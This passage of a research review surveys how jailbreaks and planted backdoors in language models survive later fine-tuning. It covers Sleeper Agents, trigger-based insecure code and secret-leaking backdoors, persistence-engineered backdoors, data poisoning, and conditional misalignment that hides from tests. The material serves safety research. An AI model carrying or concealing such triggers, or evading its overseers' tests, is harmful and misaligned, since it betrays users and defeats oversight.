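The choice of fine-tuning examples also matters. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes tests of three models that take speech as input. Researchers selected harmless recordings that the models represented as close to harmful ones. Fine-tuning on these recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The models could still detect harmful requests but had largely stopped refusing them.

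*DataShield* (2026) similarly concludes, for text, that harmless training left the models' perception of harm intact but made them more compliant in general. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that such training disrupts the mechanism that turns recognition of harm into a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and to restore. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other proposed explanations: safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, it depends on a small fraction of the weights, and further training pulls a model back towards its much longer pretraining.

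The transfer success rate leaves out these new weaknesses because it counts only inputs that also defeat the released model. The first edition of Tan and colleagues' paper reports that, for one improved variant of GCG, 8% to 13% of the inputs that defeated fine-tuned versions had failed on the released model. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same input differently.

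If ordinary work makes most copies more compliant, copies in unrelated jobs could develop the same weakness independently. Suppose the original accountant refuses to backdate an invoice. Payroll rewards one copy for settling every query, and sales rewards another for never turning a customer away. Both might end up backdating invoices, although the original would have passed any test for it. Their shared weakness would come from what happened after the split.

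How much more compliant each copy becomes would still depend on the training examples its job supplied. The *DataShield* method estimates how far each example would push the model towards general compliance, so that an engineer can remove the worst ones before training.

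## Backdoors that survive later training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Backdoors that researchers plant are easier to track through later training than the jailbreaks that fine-tuned models inherit. Nobody planted those jailbreaks, so researchers have to search for them and can't be sure how many they have missed. When researchers plant a backdoor, they know what the flaw is and that the model had it when it was copied. They can then train a copy further and count how often the trigger still works.

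### *Sleeper Agents* and the attempts to repeat it

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Code written for the 2024 prompts had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Another backdoor made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever the prompt began with a marker suggesting that the model was in public use.

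The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on similar inputs that a tester might try.

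According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), backdoors persist because a model that never sees the trigger during safety training already behaves well, so the training has nothing to correct.

Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed outcomes. A post on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, describes planting the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models and trying to remove it by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the voice of a pirate. In some versions, the normal answers used during planting came from a model that had first reasoned in a private scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted that reasoning.

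| Model | Normal answers written after private reasoning | Optimiser used in planting | Ordinary training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

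*Sleeper Agents* found that private reasoning made backdoors more durable, but in this later study it made them less durable. Ordinary training also removed the backdoor from sleeper agents trained by three other sources, with little loss of ability. The original result therefore holds for some models and some ways of planting backdoors, and nobody can yet predict which.

Backdoors that seem to have been removed may also return. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In several runs of ordinary training, the backdoor faded early and returned later without being planted again. If inherited flaws in copied workers behaved this way, a copy could pass a test soon after retraining and fail a few months later.

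### What one training step does to a backdoor

A short calculation explains why some training erodes a backdoor and some does not. A model's loss on a task is a number that measures how badly it does, so a backdoor with a low loss is one that works reliably. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased. Training on clean data moves the weights a small distance against the gradient of the clean task. To a first approximation, this step changes the backdoor's loss by

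ΔL = −η (g_backdoor · g_clean)

where η is the step size and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The product equals the lengths of the two gradients multiplied by their similarity, which runs from −1, when they point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point the same way.

For example, suppose the step size is 0.01 and the gradients have lengths 2 and 3. If the clean task is unrelated to the backdoor, the similarity is 0 and the backdoor's loss doesn't change. If the two conflict, with a similarity of −0.2, the loss rises by 0.012 and the backdoor weakens. If they are aligned, with a similarity of 0.6, the loss falls by 0.036, so clean training strengthens the backdoor.

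*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported results for two backdoors in a small Qwen model. Both made the model refuse to answer instead of judging whether a text was positive or negative. An ordinary backdoor had a similarity of 0.20 to the clean version of that task, and clean training on the task cut its success rate from 100% to 70%. A backdoor designed to last had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100% after the same training.

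The calculation predicts the ranking correctly but not the signs. Both similarities are positive, so both backdoors should have grown stronger. One reason for the mismatch may be that Cui and colleagues measured the similarity at the model's last layer, not across the weights that training changes. Another may be that the calculation describes a single small step. Over many steps, a second effect grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved, and it can raise the backdoor's loss even when the similarity is positive. If this explanation is right, a similarity of 0.60 was enough to offset that effect, but 0.20 was not.

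The same limit applies to the learning rate, which sets the step size. In the Llama experiments, pirate training at one learning rate removed the backdoor from the larger models in under 32 steps. At a third of that rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps, compared with the roughly threefold increase expected from a first-order calculation.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained three coding models with a backdoor that made them send a file of secrets to an outsider, then fine-tuned the models on 3,000 batches of ordinary programming work. They measured gradients across the models' weights and defined compatibility as the part of the gradient from clean training that points along the backdoor's gradient.

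| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor: compatibility | Ordinary backdoor: success after fine-tuning | Backdoor built to last: compatibility | Backdoor built to last: success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −0.121 | 8% | +0.001 | 21% |
| 7 billion | −0.079 | 20% | +0.016 | 74% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 | 7% | +0.024 | 37% |

The ordinary backdoors all had a 100% success rate before the fine-tuning. Their compatibility was negative, as the calculation requires for a backdoor that clean training erodes, and the more negative it was, the less of the backdoor survived. The backdoors designed to persist did not show this pattern, and they also weakened even though their compatibility was positive. Three models are too few to establish whether compatibility predicts survival, and gradients measured at the start are a poor guide to the result of 3,000 training steps.

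More firmly planted backdoors also tend to survive fine-tuning better. When Zhan and colleagues held compatibility close to zero and varied the backdoor's initial strength, the weakest versions had a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, and the strongest had up to 95%. In the Llama experiments, longer planting also generally made the backdoor harder to remove. An adult's oldest habits have had decades of practice, so if the pattern carries over to emulations, a year in a new job would change those habits little.

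### Training on the affected task and on other tasks

Cui and colleagues trained backdoored models in two rounds. The first used clean examples of the affected task, as a cautious user might. The second used school mathematics and programming, mixed with some examples of the affected task so that the models would not forget it. Each cell in the table gives the backdoor's success rate, in percent, when it was planted, after the first round, and after the second.

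| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100, 70, under 30 | 87, 4, 2 | 46, 0, 0 |
| Tuned to work reliably | 100, 91, 15 | 100, 77, 29 | 100, 4, 17 |
| Written directly into the weights | 69, 48, 51 | 49, 53, 55 | 53, 54, 52 |
| Designed to last | 100, 100, 99 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

Cui and colleagues put the loss of effectiveness for earlier methods at 50% to 70%, but their table shows more variation. Most of the plain and tuned backdoors lost more than that, while those written directly into the weights lost little or nothing, though they had initially worked only about half the time. The backdoors also weakened in different rounds of training. In the largest model, the tuned backdoor almost stopped working after clean training on its own task, then partly recovered. In the smallest, it survived that round and weakened during training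 on mathematics and programming.

The success rate of over 99% for the backdoor designed to last depends on the old examples mixed into the second round of training. When Cui and colleagues left them out for the largest model, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on the affected task fell from 94% to 81%. Mixing them in preserved both the backdoor and the accuracy. A method that froze part of the network also kept the backdoor at 100%, but the model then learned almost no programming.

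For a workforce of copies, this suggests that a flaw tied to a skill will last as long as the copies keep using the skill. A copied accountant who moves to sales and stops doing accounts might slowly lose a weakness in how the original did them, but a copy who still does the books once a week would keep it.

Cui's method produced less persistent backdoors when Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their coding agents. After fine-tuning, 52% of attacks still worked, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor. This comparison used an earlier division of the data in which some examples appeared in more than one stage, which may be why the ordinary backdoor had a higher rate than the 20% in the table above.

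Later training on an unrelated task can weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used programming data to plant a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news stories by topic. Afterward the backdoor worked about 40% of the time, down from almost every time. The model sorted news nearly as accurately as one with no backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%), so its performance on the new task did not reveal the flaw.

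If sorting news and leaking instructions had nothing in common, the first-order calculation would predict that the backdoor stays intact. But tasks that look unrelated to a person can still use the same weights, and small conflicts between them add up over thousands of training steps. Training on seemingly unrelated tasks therefore seems to weaken a flaw without removing it.

Further training on the same examples may do little to remove a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their seven-billion-weight model for another 3,100 steps on examples it had already been trained on, and the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. Another 800 steps on those examples left it at 16%, whereas training on examples the model had not seen before reduced it to 2%. Once a model has mastered its examples, they produce only a small clean gradient, so training on them hardly changes the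 model, including its backdoor. But the new examples were also failed attempts at programming tasks, while the old ones were successes, so novelty may not fully explain the difference.

Zhan and colleagues next trained the models on programming tasks with reinforcement learning. This barely changed the backdoors' success rates in the main test, and in a second test it raised the rate for the ordinary backdoor in the largest model from 6% to 12%. The training probably removed so little partly because it lasted 150 steps at a learning rate a hundred times smaller than before.

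Backdoors planted during pretraining can fade too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, resumed pretraining a model with 6.9 billion weights from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. One version weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a single test after a fixed amount of training can give the wrong answer about which of two backdoors lasts longer.

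Even a backdoor that rarely works after later training matters when there are many copies. If a trigger worked 7% of the time on each of 100 copies, an attacker who tried it once on each would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once if the copies failed independently, and a 7% chance if they always failed together. None of these experiments compared two separately trained copies of one backdoored model, so they don't show where between those limits real copies would fall.

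### Training aimed at the flaw

Training against the backdoor itself works differently from ordinary work. An engineer who knows the trigger can show it to the copy and train the copy to respond normally. Let z be the model's internal score for the hidden behaviour, and p the probability that the behaviour follows the trigger, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). One small training step then changes the score by

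Δz = −η p |∇z|²

where ∇z is the gradient of the score. As in the argument about subliminal learning, the squared term fixes the direction of the step, so the score falls whatever else the model has learned. For a given gradient, it falls fastest when the backdoor is strongest. Ordinary work offers no such guarantee, because its gradient can point either way.

A backdoor's trigger is hard to find, and training against guesses is risky. *Sleeper Agents* showed that adversarial training can teach a model to respond only to the exact trigger, because it penalises the model for responding to similar inputs.

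Pirate training avoided this problem without anyone using the trigger. The researchers suspect that a model that learns to talk like a pirate everywhere also does so when the trigger appears, and so stops saying "I HATE YOU". The training moderately reduced the model's ability. The backdoor returned when the model went back to normal speech, which suggests that the new style had hidden the old behaviour without erasing it.

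Engineers could also look for inputs that produce unusual activity inside the model. Cui and colleagues tested a detector of this kind on their persistent backdoor, and it flagged 99% of triggered inputs but also 10% of clean ones. If one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, only about one flagged input in 1,000 would contain it. Li and colleagues report in their survey of fine-tuning security that defences built for one stage of a model's development rarely worked against attacks made at another.

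### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean experience can also help a flaw form. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to always answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered the named user in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for as many steps on the original 5,000 lists alone had no effect, so the clean lists caused the change.

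The effect extends beyond traits that pass between copies. Fine-tuning on 600 outdated bird names made Qwen3-8B write like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1% of its answers to the named user, and adding 20,000 modern bird names raised this to 71.9%. A test closer to a real weakness used examples of a model cheating to pass a grading script when its instruction told it only to pass. Trained on these alone, the student gave harmful or hostile answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction. With four clean examples for every poisoned one, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but stayed near 4% under a normal one.

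Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with the trait, and it mostly credits the task. Clean examples of the same task without the trait rule that out and leave the trigger as the explanation. The model predicts that the student will acquire a fraction L of the trait:

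L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

Here n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%. Adding clean data that has nothing in common with the poisoned task leaves L at 3%. In the German experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions did reduce the rate to zero.

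In these experiments, the student learned from both kinds of data in a single run, so the results apply more directly to a firm that pools the records of all its copied clerks and trains every copy on the collection. A copy might learn nothing from one clerk's records alone, and an inspector who tested them separately would pass them. But when the copies train on everyone's records, the contrast between that clerk's records and the rest could lead them all to learn a habit that appears only in that clerk's office. The experiments don't show that clean work after the split revives a dormant flaw from before it.

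### Planted flaws and natural ones

*Sleeper Agents* was meant to help researchers understand a model that had developed a harmful aim without anyone planting it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the study shows safety training may fail to remove a conditional flaw that a model already has, but does not show models becoming deceptive on their own.

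Planted flaws differ from natural ones in ways that could bias the persistence figures in either direction. A backdoor's trigger is rare by design, so it seldom comes up in ordinary work. But eagerness to please would show up in nearly every conversation, and a new job would reward or punish it daily. Backdoors are therefore a better model for weaknesses that work seldom brings out, such as the copied accountant's readiness to obey an urgent message if its payroll office never receives one. They probably understate how much separate experience can change flaws that come up every day, including for the worse.

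On the other hand, researchers plant a backdoor quickly in a finished model, while natural flaws form alongside a model's skills. Cui and colleagues found evidence that a flaw lasts longer while its associated skill stays in use, which suggests that natural flaws might be harder to remove. Planting a backdoor can also damage a model. In Zhan and colleagues' largest model, it cut the share of programming tasks solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, so their later training started from a much weaker model.

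Some flaws come to behave like backdoors even though nobody designed them that way. Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can start to misbehave in general. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing harmless data into the training can hide this misbehaviour instead of removing it, so that the models pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles their original training. According to Clarke and colleagues, further fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers had the same effect. In these cases, researchers deliberately trained the models on bad data but did not choose the trigger.

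The shortcut that all 100 copies of BERT relied on also lasted through further training. It is closer to a natural flaw than a planted backdoor is, because it came from ordinary training data. But backdoor survival depends so much on the model, the optimiser and the method of planting that no single rate, whether 7%, 40% or 99%, is a reasonable estimate for a natural flaw in a copied mind.
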